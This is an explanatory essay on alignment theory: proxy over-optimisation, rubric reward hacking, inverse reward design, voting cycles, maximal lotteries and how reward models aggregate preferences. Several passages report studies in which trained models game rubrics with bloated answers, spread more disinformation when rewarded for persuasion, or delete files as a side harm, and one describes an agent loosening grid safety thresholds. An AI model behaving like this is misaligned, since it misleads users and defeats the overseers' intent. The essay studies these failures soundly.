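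Another objection is that real systems don't optimise to the limit. In the twelve-unit example, an AI that stopped halfway would have been ideal. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general version. Under a weak condition, some proxy carrying very little information about the true reward can still improve on the starting point, if a penalty keeps the AI close to its initial behaviour. But the theorem doesn't give developers a way to find the safe amount of optimisation. The paper also proves that making a fixed, outcome-based target safe for a sufficiently capable AI would take a prohibitive amount of information. In its example, an agent running an electricity grid gets credit for preventing outages, so it loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. This second proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome,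 or one cluster of similar outcomes, gives no information about the value of the others, which probably exaggerates the difficulty.

The harm from extra optimisation also depends on the proxy's errors. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), pushing the proxy higher eventually achieves nothing if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme true values, and makes matters worse if they are more common still.

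### What happens when language models train on incomplete targets

Developers now often train chatbots on *rubrics*, lists of criteria that another model checks one by one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical questions. Three frontier models then compared its answers with those of the original model. When the judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, and less than 9% was on criteria that rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. The theorem predicts this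 pattern, though the researchers did not test whether adding the missing criteria would reverse it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes much of it to adding the criteria up. Training raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text. When the researchers grouped the same rubric criteria and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it, the model recovered a third of the loss. So even an attribute that the target includes can suffer if gains on attributes that are easier to satisfy can offset it. Omission probably explains some of the rest, since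 no criterion in the rubrics penalised burying the advice. Milder optimisation didn't help much, since a stronger KL penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria only once it was strong enough to stop the model learning.

Attributes left out of the target do not always get worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models were told to be truthful, but the training rewarded only winning. Harmful behaviour increased in nine out of ten comparisons. For example, the share of one model's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though it became more engaging, presumably because truth and engagement did not conflict in its case.

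### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its present level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that any gain in the proxy is then a real gain, if the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the person would with everything else unchanged. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 5, 5, an AI under this rule can move only the two units in the mentioned attributes. Those are already split as well as they can be, so the AI does neither harm nor good.

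The practical difficulty is that the AI has to avoid disturbing things nobody listed. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested frontier coding agents on this. One task was to write a script that appends one file to another and can run repeatedly without adding the same text twice. An agent managed this by emptying the source file. On average, the agents completed 95% of tasks, but only 37% without the particular harm being checked for. The researchers had selected tasks on which weaker agents did harm, so these figures don't show how often agents do such harm in ordinary use.

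People can also update the proxy as the world changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's method, the person mentions the J attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the extra utility per extra unit of resource, and chooses again before the AI has moved far. When the four attributes are at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the first two have a sensitivity of 0.50 and the last two 0.22, so the person mentions the first two and stops when all four are equal. This only works if the AI wastes nothing. An AI that could destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere would be safe only if the person switched it off at once.

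Updating can also get stuck. At the split 1, 1, 1, 9, which is worth 6.00, three attributes tie for most sensitive, and a two-attribute proxy has to leave one out. Combining the two remedies solves this. The person includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, freezes the others, and repeats. The split becomes 5, 1, 1, 5 (worth 6.47), then 3, 3, 1, 5 (6.70), then 3, 3, 3, 3. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure reaches the best state when utility is concave and the resource constraint is convex. It requires the person to see every attribute, which raters often can't, and the AI to let the person change its target.

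Updating the target could help the wheelchair users. If value is logarithmic, the average sensitivity of access is 0.2 divided by its amount, so access becomes the town's most urgent need once it falls below about 0.24 units. But each new survey has to reach at least one of the two people who would report this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes varying the target more automatically, by scoring a model on a random selection of the rubric's criteria at each training step. This changes which listed criteria count, but it can't add a missing one.

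*Inverse reward design* instead changes how the AI interprets its target. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the probability of a designer writing a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × the true reward the proxy earns in the training environment)

where β is higher for more skilful designers. In their example, Alice designs a robot to cross grass and dirt, and never thinks about lava. Compare two guesses about what she really wants, one indifferent to lava and one that penalises it heavily. The training environment has no lava, so her proxy earns the same under both guesses, and her silence is no reason to favour either. The robot keeps both guesses and takes the route that does best under the worse of them, which avoids the lava. In simulations, this robot entered lava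 less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. By the same reasoning, if the town's designers had tested their target only on plans that kept the air clean, its silence about air would not show that residents don't care.

The method works only if something close to the true reward is among the guesses. It also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also choose whatever does best under the worst reward consistent with the feedback, and they calculate how large the remaining loss could be. If that loss is too large, the developer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

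*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends inverse reward design to several proxy rewards, each written for a different environment, and treats them as independent evidence about one true reward. That suits a single designer who thinks about one environment at a time. If the proxies came from 100 residents, there might be no single true reward behind them, and the method would treat the residents' disagreements as mistakes.

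## Does majority rule still give an answer when people disagree along many dimensions?

Suppose the developers' target leaves nothing out, and they know exactly how every resident ranks every plan. They still need a rule for combining those rankings. The obvious candidate is majority rule, which ranks one plan above another if more residents prefer it. This works well when residents disagree along a single dimension. But when they disagree along two or more, usually every plan has an alternative that a majority prefers.

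### What Arrow proved

The 23 ballots on the chatbot's three replies show that majority rule can fail to pick a winner. Reply A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so every reply loses to another. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it, and it can occur even when each voter's ranking is consistent. Ranked Pairs put B first only by ignoring the narrowest majority, A's win over B.

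Arrow's theorem shows that changing the rule moves the problem elsewhere. It concerns rules that turn a finite group's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, and it sets five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking is consistent, so it contains no cycles.
- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of X against Y depends only on how each person ranks those two. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.
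- No one person's ranking always decides the result.

No rule meets all five conditions, though majority rule fails only the second. The Borda count always gives a consistent ranking but fails independence. It chose C on the 23 ballots, but if the developer withdraws A, which came last, B beats C by 13 to 10. Such reversals are awkward for a chatbot, because the candidate replies depend on what the model happened to generate.

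The theorem applies only to rules that use rankings alone. Averaging utilities avoids the theorem's result, but only if one person's utilities can be compared with another's.

### Why one dimension is easy

Another option is to drop the first condition and assume that people's rankings have some structure. Suppose the only issue is when the town's bars close, and five residents' ideal times are 10 pm, 11 pm, midnight, 1 am and 3 am. Their preferences are *single-peaked* if each resident, given any two times on the same side of their ideal, prefers the one closer to it.

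Midnight then beats every alternative. The three residents whose ideal is midnight or earlier vote for it over any later time, and the three whose ideal is midnight or later vote for it over any earlier time. The economist Duncan Black published the general result, the *median voter theorem*, in 1948. If the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked, the median voter's ideal is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other one head to head. *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting* (Miller, 2014) also proves that majorities cannot cycle among the remaining options.

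The 23 ballots do not have this structure, because each of the three replies comes last on at least one ballot. If the replies lay along a line and preferences were single-peaked, nobody would rank the middle one last.

### Why two dimensions are enough for a cycle

Now let the town decide how much to change its annual spending on nightlife and on parks, in millions. Three residents have ideal points (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 5), and each prefers whichever plan is nearer to their own. The table gives squared distances, so lower numbers are better:

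| Plan | Resident 1, ideal (0, 0) | Resident 2, ideal (6, 0) | Resident 3, ideal (3, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (3, 0) | 9.00 | 9.00 | 25.00 |
| Y = (3, 1.67) | 11.79 | 11.79 | 11.09 |
| Z = (1.2, 2) | 5.44 | 27.04 | 12.24 |

X beats Y with the votes of Residents 1 and 2. Z beats X with the votes of 1 and 3. Y beats Z with the votes of 2 and 3. Each majority is a different pair of residents, and each pair wants to move in a different direction. A line has only two directions, and at the median neither has a majority.

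A plane can represent any set of rankings of three options, including the 23 ballots. According to *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024), when voters prefer nearer options, a space with one fewer dimension than the number of options can represent any set of rankings. An embedding with more dimensions can therefore represent more of the ways people might rank a model's outputs.

Ideal points in a plane have a Condorcet winner only in very special arrangements. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters and no two at the winning point, one voter's ideal must be exactly at that point and the rest must pair off on opposite sides of it. Five residents at (0, 0), (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, −10) satisfy this, and (0, 0) wins. If the second resident moves from (10, 0) to (10, 1), three of the five prefer a point slightly north and very slightly west of the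 centre. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, extended the requirement to large populations, modelled as a continuous spread of voters. Every wedge drawn from the winning point must contain the same share of people as the opposite wedge. They note one exception, which is that if enough people share exactly the same ideal, it can win without this symmetry.

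Without a winner, majority votes can lead almost anywhere. Richard McKelvey proved this in 1976 for voters who prefer nearer options. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to nearly any continuous preferences. Starting from plan X, the three residents could vote as follows:

| Vote | New plan | Supporters | Their squared distances, before and after |
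|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1.3, 2.6) | 1 and 3 | 9.00 to 8.45; 25.00 to 24.25 |
| 2 | (7, 7.5) | 2 and 3 | 60.05 to 57.25; 24.25 to 22.25 |
| 3 | (7, −7.4) | 1 and 2 | 105.25 to 103.76; 57.25 to 55.76 |

All three residents are now worse off than under X. Resident 1's squared distance has risen from 9 to 104, Resident 2's from 9 to 56 and Resident 3's from 25 to 170. The general proof works the same way. Miller explains that whenever there is no winner, every plan loses to some other plan further from the middle of the voters. The organiser can therefore use a sequence of votes to move the plan outward until it is so remote that a majority prefers any target the organiser likes. A developer who kept replacing an AI's behaviour with whatever a majority of raters preferred could not be sure of improving it, and whoever chose the comparisons could strongly influence the result.

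### How much disorder is there really?

If the population is large and evenly spread, it takes many votes to move far from the centre. A *median line* has no more than half the ideal points on either side, and the *yolk* is the smallest circle that touches every median line. Miller shows that one vote can take the town at most two yolk radii further from the centre. For the three residents the radius is about 1.7, which is large compared with the distances between them, so three votes were enough to take the town far from the centre. In simulations, the radius shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of voters once there are many of them. But the yolk can still be large if the voters are polarised. Miller's example has 218 voters in one cluster and 217 in another, which gives a much larger yolk on the majority's side. If one voter changes clusters, the yolk moves to the other side.

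The town could also require more than a bare majority to change a plan. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large the majority must be for some plan to be safe from replacement. Suppose the possible plans form a closed, bounded set without holes or dents, and preferences are continuous and convex, meaning roughly that people like compromises. In m dimensions, some plan is safe if, and in general only if, a challenger needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. That is two-thirds in two dimensions and about 97% in thirty. The worst case is m + 1 voters whose ideal plans lie at the corners of a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, because all but one of them can agree on a move from any plan inside that shape. For a finite list of T options, the threshold is (T − 1)/T, so with 1,000 candidate replies a challenger would need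 more than 99.9% of the votes, a rule so strict that it would protect bad plans as well as good ones.

Much lower thresholds are enough if people's views are spread out smoothly. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found conditions under which a 64% requirement eliminates all cycles. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, weakened those conditions and showed that no plan wins more than about 64% of the vote against the average ideal point, however many dimensions there are. If people prefer plans closer to their own ideal points, the main condition is that those points fill a convex region, with a density that has one broad hump and no separate clusters.

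The result holds because the people who prefer a challenger to the average point all lie on one side of a straight cut, with the average point on the other. If the ideal points evenly fill an m-dimensional convex region, such a cut can separate at most a fraction 1 − (m/(m + 1))^m of them from the average point. This limit rises with m but never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

| Dimensions | Greenberg's worst case | Ideal points spread evenly over a convex region |
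|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 57.8% |
| 30 | 96.8% | 62.6% |

The three residents show why the condition matters. Their average ideal point, plan Y, loses to X by two votes to one, or 67%, which exceeds the limit because the residents are three isolated points. A divided town can exceed the limit by more. If 70% of residents want roughly one thing and 30% want something very different, the average lies between the two groups, and 70% will vote to move it toward the larger one. The result is therefore more reassuring about ordinary differences of degree than about issues such as gambling or divorce, if opinion on them forms two camps.

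A related argument is that politics rarely uses all the dimensions available. Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, start from Greenberg's worst case but assume that candidates offer only platforms that fit a few ideological dimensions, chosen at random. As the number of issues grows, almost surely no simple majority can beat the average voter's position. This could help explain why legislatures are more stable than McKelvey's theorem suggests. The result applies less obviously to an AI, which could propose a plan that combines the issues in ways no party would.

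### How often do cycles occur?

In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) ask how likely cycles are in the data developers use to train chatbots. They first prove that, when there are no ties, responses can be scored in a way that agrees with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. A reward model gives each response one score, so it must contradict at least one majority in every cycle.

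They then prove that, with as few as three raters, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. In the simplest case, each rater ranks the responses independently at random. With three raters and three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings are cyclic, or 5.6%. But ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so on average between six and seven of them form cycles. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, though more slowly. With three raters, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so a hundred times as many responses make a winner about a tenth as likely.

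Real raters do not rank at random, but the theorem also covers raters who tend to favour some responses, as long as their choices are independent and no response is more than a fixed number of times as attractive as another. These conditions might fit many polished answers to a contested question, but they are a poor fit for a list that includes both good answers and gibberish. Agreement among raters can reverse the conclusion. In a model with three candidates, *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) proves that once voters' opinions are correlated strongly enough, the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches 1 as the number of *voters* grows.

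Political elections nearly always have a winner in the sense of an option that beats every rival head to head. *BallotRank* (2026) found one in all but two of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States, and in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections. The rate was only 73.6% in 22,309 polls on all sorts of topics from a free internet voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports a winner in 86% of a varied collection of elections but in only 37% of rankings of cities. Another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one rival but lost to none, so not all the cases without a winner are cycles.

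Cycles seem to be common when the voters are different criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters choosing between language models. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of a standard knowledge test, though it searched every group of three measures and every group of three models, so each subject had many chances to produce one. By contrast, *TASTE* (2026) had designers judge AI-generated graphics on nine criteria, one at a time. On every criterion, cycles appeared no more often than the 21% expected from random rankings, and on four they appeared significantly less often. The designers apparently shared a weak common ordering and differed mainly by chance.

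Both results fit the theory, since judging a single criterion is close to judging along one dimension. But neither measures how often people's overall preferences among chatbot replies form cycles. That rate probably differs a lot between a request to fix a spreadsheet and a question about religion.

### Choosing a probability mix

If every option loses to another, the AI could choose at random, using a *maximal lottery* to set each option's probability. When one option is drawn from a maximal lottery and another from any rival lottery, a randomly chosen person prefers the first at least half the time, counting a tie as half. The mathematician Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965. At least one maximal lottery always exists for a finite list of options.

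In a symmetric cycle, two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives each option a probability of 1/3. If the rival is always A, the lottery's chance of being preferred is

1/3 × 1/2 (A against itself) + 1/3 × 1/3 (B against A) + 1/3 × 2/3 (C against A) = 1/2

The same holds for B and C, and therefore for any mixture of the three. An uneven lottery can lose. For example, if it picks A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each, a rival that always offers C is preferred 54% of the time.

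When the majorities differ in size, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. On the 23 ballots, B beats C by 3 votes, C beats A by 7 and A beats B by 1, so the probabilities are 3/11 for A, 7/11 for B and 1/11 for C. The Borda winner, C, is the least likely reply.

*Nash learning from human feedback* applies this idea to language models. Developers train a preference model to predict how likely people are to prefer one output to another. Because the model scores pairs, it can represent a cycle. Two policies then compete to produce the output that people prefer, and training looks for an equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing. In practice, the policy often plays against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues explain that for one prompt with a finite list of responses, the equilibrium is the maximal lottery. Developers usually add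 a KL penalty for both players, which makes the equilibrium unique but changes the probabilities. When the data are anonymous comparisons, no rule can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of welfare than this method.

Liu and colleagues argue that the method can preserve minority preferences, because a policy trained hard on a single reward tends to collapse to one response. But they prove that, if there are no ties, the equilibrium mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. In one of their examples, a response preferred to its three rivals by majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% gets all the probability. So a minority of 49% may get nothing, while a much smaller group may get a share because the response it favors happens to be in a cycle.

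Randomising also has a drawback that doesn't show up in head-to-head votes. The lottery over the town's plans X, Y and Z gives each a probability of 1/3. Suppose each resident's utility is minus the squared distance between the chosen plan and their ideal. The lottery's average squared distance is 8.7 for Resident 1, 15.9 for Resident 2 and 16.1 for Resident 3. Adopting the average of the three plans, (2.4, 1.22), would lower these figures to 7.3, 14.5 and 14.6, making everyone better off. The same is true of any lottery over different plans if the average plan is possible and people's dislike of a plan grows more than proportionately with its distance from their ideal. The objection is weaker when there is no such average, as may be the case with two chatbot replies.

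Randomness matters less for a choice the AI makes millions of times than for one it makes once. Over many conversations, a chatbot can give each reply its intended share. A town that builds one tram line draws only once, and the losers may reasonably ask why a random number decided the outcome. Even with a chatbot, two people who ask the same question can get opposite advice, and an auditor needs many samples to tell whether the system is following its target. The lottery also depends on the list of options. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of a response doesn't affect the lottery, but adding a near copy can, no matter how close the copy is.

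Offering a short menu of options avoids the randomness. *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2026) explains a recent proof that every election has a set of at most five options such that no majority prefers any single outside option to all of them. A chatbot could show five replies and let the user pick, but the town would still have to choose one of its five plans.

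## What happens when one reward model is fitted to everyone?

Developers who use RLHF pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model to them, rather than holding a vote or drawing lots. The model's scores then determine whose preferences prevail. A model that can give every output any score ends up ranking outputs by the Borda count. Real reward models compute their scores from an embedding, and this restriction can lead them to score one output below another even when every rater prefers the first.

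### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose the developers know, for one prompt, the share P(y ≻ z) of people who prefer output y to output z, for every pair. Suppose also that each output can have any score r. Bradley–Terry training then picks the scores that minimise the average, over all pairs, of

−P(y ≻ z) × log σ(r(y) − r(z))

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

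average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The left side is y's Borda score, if a comparison of y with itself counts as a tie. The right side is a strictly increasing function of r(y), and this function is the same for every output, so an output with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

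Suppose 55% of people rank three replies A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 0.55 | 0 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 0.225 | −0.99 |

A majority puts A first, but B gets the highest reward. The fitted model predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, when only 45% do, because the same score for B also has to account for the fact that everyone prefers B to C.

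Training the policy magnifies the gap. With the usual KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales. If the three replies start out equally likely, B's probability rises to 55% with β = 1 and to more than 99% with β = 10.

B may still be the better choice. Nobody ranks it last, while 45% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises over polarising options, and note the standard criticism that it rewards blandness. Which reply gives higher welfare depends on how strongly people feel, which the comparisons don't record.

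Developers often replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. This can reverse the result, even though it looks like routine data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, the scores then follow the *Copeland rule*, which ranks outputs by the number of head-to-head majorities they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

### Paraphrases can change the winner

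The Borda count depends on which options are listed, which matters here because language models tend to produce the same answer in many wordings. Suppose the data contain nine wordings of reply B, and people split evenly between any two of them. Each wording scores 0.45 against A, 1 against C and 0.5 against each of the other eight, averaging 0.545. A still scores 0.55 against every other reply, so it now has the highest reward, although nobody's opinion of the three answers has changed.

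Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that standard Bradley–Terry training has this weakness even when the copies are almost exact. They fix this by weighting each output by the share of the space of possible outputs that lies closer to it than to any other output in the data. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two outputs' weights.

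In one of their examples, the possible outputs fill a unit square, and the data contain outputs at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third output at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third output and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, a total of 0.42, which is about what the third had alone. In the same way, nine wordings of B would share roughly the weight of one, and B would stay ahead of A.

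Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With standard training, descriptions that stressed romance had the highest average reward at first, but descriptions that stressed art did after the researchers added near-copies to the data. With the weights, adding the near-copies hardly changed the averages. The researchers built this case to show the problem, so it doesn't measure how often near-copies distort real reward models.

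The repair also relies heavily on the embedding, because the proof assumes that people's utilities change smoothly with distance in it, so that each person values nearby outputs almost equally. This is reasonable when two outputs differ only by a synonym, but it could fail badly when two medical answers are identical except for a dose of 5 milligrams in one and 50 in the other.

### How a reward model can overrule everyone

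The Borda count never reverses a unanimous preference, so a model with unrestricted scores can't either. But such a model can't score outputs that weren't in its training data. A real reward model generalises by calculating every score from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest version of this problem, which they call *linear social choice*. Each output is a list of features, each rater ranks outputs by a weighted sum of those features, and the reward model must also be a weighted sum. They prove that the fitted reward can rank output A below output B even though every rater prefers A. This can happen even with every rater's complete ranking, both with the Bradley–Terry loss and with a broad class of other convex loss functions.

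A small example shows how this can come about. Suppose replies have two features, detail and warmth. Two-thirds of raters always choose the more detailed reply, and the other third always choose the warmer one. The data contain many comparisons of the first two kinds below and few of the third:

| Frequency | First reply's extra detail | First reply's extra warmth | Share preferring the first reply |
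|---|---|---|---|
| Common | +1 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Common | +3 | −1 | 2/3 |
| Rare | +1 | +1 | Everyone |

Let the reward be a × detail + b × warmth. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a score gap of log 2, or 0.69. The two common comparisons therefore require a − b = 0.69 and 3a − b = 0.69, so a = 0 and b = −0.69. Detail gets no weight because the majority is the same size whether the extra detail is one point or three. Warmth gets a negative weight because the more popular reply is one point less warm in both cases. Every rater prefers a reply that is better on both features, but the fitted model scores it 0.69 lower than its rival. If the data include one unanimous comparison for every hundred of each common kind, the gap shrinks to 0.55, but the model still ranks the worse reply higher.

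Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to comparisons competing for influence over parameters of limited size. When raters disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large score gap in either direction, which limits how large the parameters can be. Comparisons that are common, or whose outputs are far apart in the embedding, have the most influence over the values the parameters take within that limit. A unanimous comparison that is rare, or between two similar outputs, may have almost no influence.

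Thousands of raters rarely agree completely, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI. A response could then be more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another and still get a lower reward. Even with human raters, a method that can overrule all of them presumably can't be relied on to respect a 95% majority.

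A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. They conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers, the networks behind current language models. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often deployed reward models violate unanimity.

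### Repairs and their costs

Hollender and Kraiczy's own remedy is to keep the standard training method and change the data. They treat each comparison as an arrow from one output to the other in the embedding. If the arrows all have the same length and point in every direction equally often, and at least two raters have different preferences, the fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about outputs that aren't in the data. In the example, neither detail nor warmth could then have a negative weight.

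Both conditions matter, since Hollender and Kraiczy also construct a failure in which the directions are uniform but the lengths aren't. Developers can equalise the lengths by dividing each arrow by its length before calculating the loss. Evening out the directions is harder and means giving more weight to comparisons in neglected directions, or collecting new comparisons where there are none. An embedding with thousands of numbers has far more directions than a dataset could cover evenly, and many of them may not correspond to any two replies a person could sensibly compare. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough.

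Their remedy doesn't guarantee majority rule either. Even with ideal data, the fitted reward can contradict majority preferences that contain no cycles. They doubt that this is a defect. If 51% of raters want one thing and 49% want another, strict majority rule requires the reward to follow the 51% completely and to switch sides when a few people change their minds. A developer may prefer a compromise.

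Ge and colleagues replace the training method instead. Penalising the model only for contradicting majorities satisfies majority rule where it can, but no linear rule based only on which side has the majority can guarantee unanimity. Their solution considers only rankings that some linear reward can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. From the outputs that can come first in such a ranking, it picks the one with the most majority wins, then fills each later place the same way. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) writes such requirements as the constraints of a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. One version guarantees unanimity and agreement with cycle-free majorities, and a stricter one also puts any Condorcet winner first. These methods need reliable information about which preferences are unanimous and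 which way each majority goes, which developers with one comparison per pair of outputs don't have.

### Does a richer embedding help?

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) show in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that adding features to a reward model whose features are too crude exchanges one source of error for another. They study the *excess loss*, which is how much the model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows the exact share of raters on each side of every comparison.

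Let p be the true share of raters who prefer one output to another, and let q be the average of p over all the pairs that look the same in the embedding. Dong and colleagues prove that

excess loss = average KL(p, q) + average KL(q, σ(score gap))

where KL again measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is the *embedding loss*, the information lost when the embedding treats different outputs as identical. The second is the *agreement cost*, the error that remains because a single list of scores can't match the averaged shares.

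In the paper's example, three replies with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a Condorcet cycle in which every majority is two-thirds.

- An embedding that keeps only the first feature can't distinguish the first reply from the third. They must have the same score, so the model predicts an even split where the true split is two to one.
- An embedding that keeps both features can distinguish all three, but the scores still can't fit. Each step around the cycle needs a gap of log 2, and the gaps around any loop add up to zero, not 3 log 2. The best the model can do is give all three replies the same score.

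The excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases. It consists entirely of embedding loss with one feature and entirely of agreement cost with two.

For the general case, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound. If e is the average squared difference between p and q, then

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × C

Here C is a weighted probability that three random outputs, as seen through the embedding, form a cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least a margin δ. The term ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)). The bound applies to rewards whose score gaps stay within limits set by q. If each larger embedding preserves every distinction the smaller one made, adding dimensions never increases e, but it can reveal cycles hidden inside merged outputs, which tends to raise C.

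Dong and colleagues measured both terms on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: ratings of jokes from Jester, rankings of types of sushi, and human judgments of chatbot replies from MT-Bench. They used pretrained language models to embed the jokes, sushi types and replies. In each case, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the dimension increased, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. The pattern was similar for *direct preference optimisation*, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. They also simulated ten rounds of updating the embedding and the reward together, and the total loss went up, so joint training may not find the best dimension by itself.

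The theory doesn't establish that a best intermediate dimension exists. Dong and colleagues prove that a lower limit on C rises with dimension, but they acknowledge that C itself might not, and that the total loss might have more than one minimum. The limit is also weak, because with δ = 0.1 it is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless q is typically within about three percentage points of p.

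There is also reason to doubt that extra dimensions do harm on their own. If a larger embedding preserves all the distinctions of a smaller one, any reward calculated from the smaller embedding can also be calculated from the larger one. So with no limits on the score gaps, adding dimensions can't raise the lowest achievable excess loss. When the measured total does rise, the cause must be something else, such as limits on the score gaps, incomplete training or embeddings that don't preserve earlier distinctions. A larger embedding may also generalise worse from limited data, but that is a separate problem from cycles. It is more certain that a richer embedding can't remove the error that cycles cause. Removing it takes a different kind of model, such as the pairwise one that Nash learning uses.

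### Welfare as a linear problem

When comparisons are pooled, developers can't tell who wanted what. If they knew each person's utility function, perhaps from a model that distinguishes between raters, they could try to maximise welfare directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that doing so is easier than it looks when everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same fixed features.

Suppose an AI will face a known set of questions, each with two possible answers. For each question, let α be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let t be the probability that the AI gives the first answer, minus one half. The system's *impact* is the average of t × α over all the questions, weighted by how often each comes up. It is a list of numbers, one for each feature, however many people or questions there are.

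A person's welfare, measured relative to what they would get from an AI that answers by tossing a coin, is the sum of their feature weights, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the AI's impact. Average welfare is the same sum with everyone's average weights. Welfare is therefore a linear function of the AI's impact, although it is a complicated function of the AI's parameters. The achievable impacts form a convex shape with flat sides, and maximising a linear function over such a shape is easy. Each impact inside the shape corresponds to a definite setting of the parameters, so developers can choose the impact first and then find a model that produces it.

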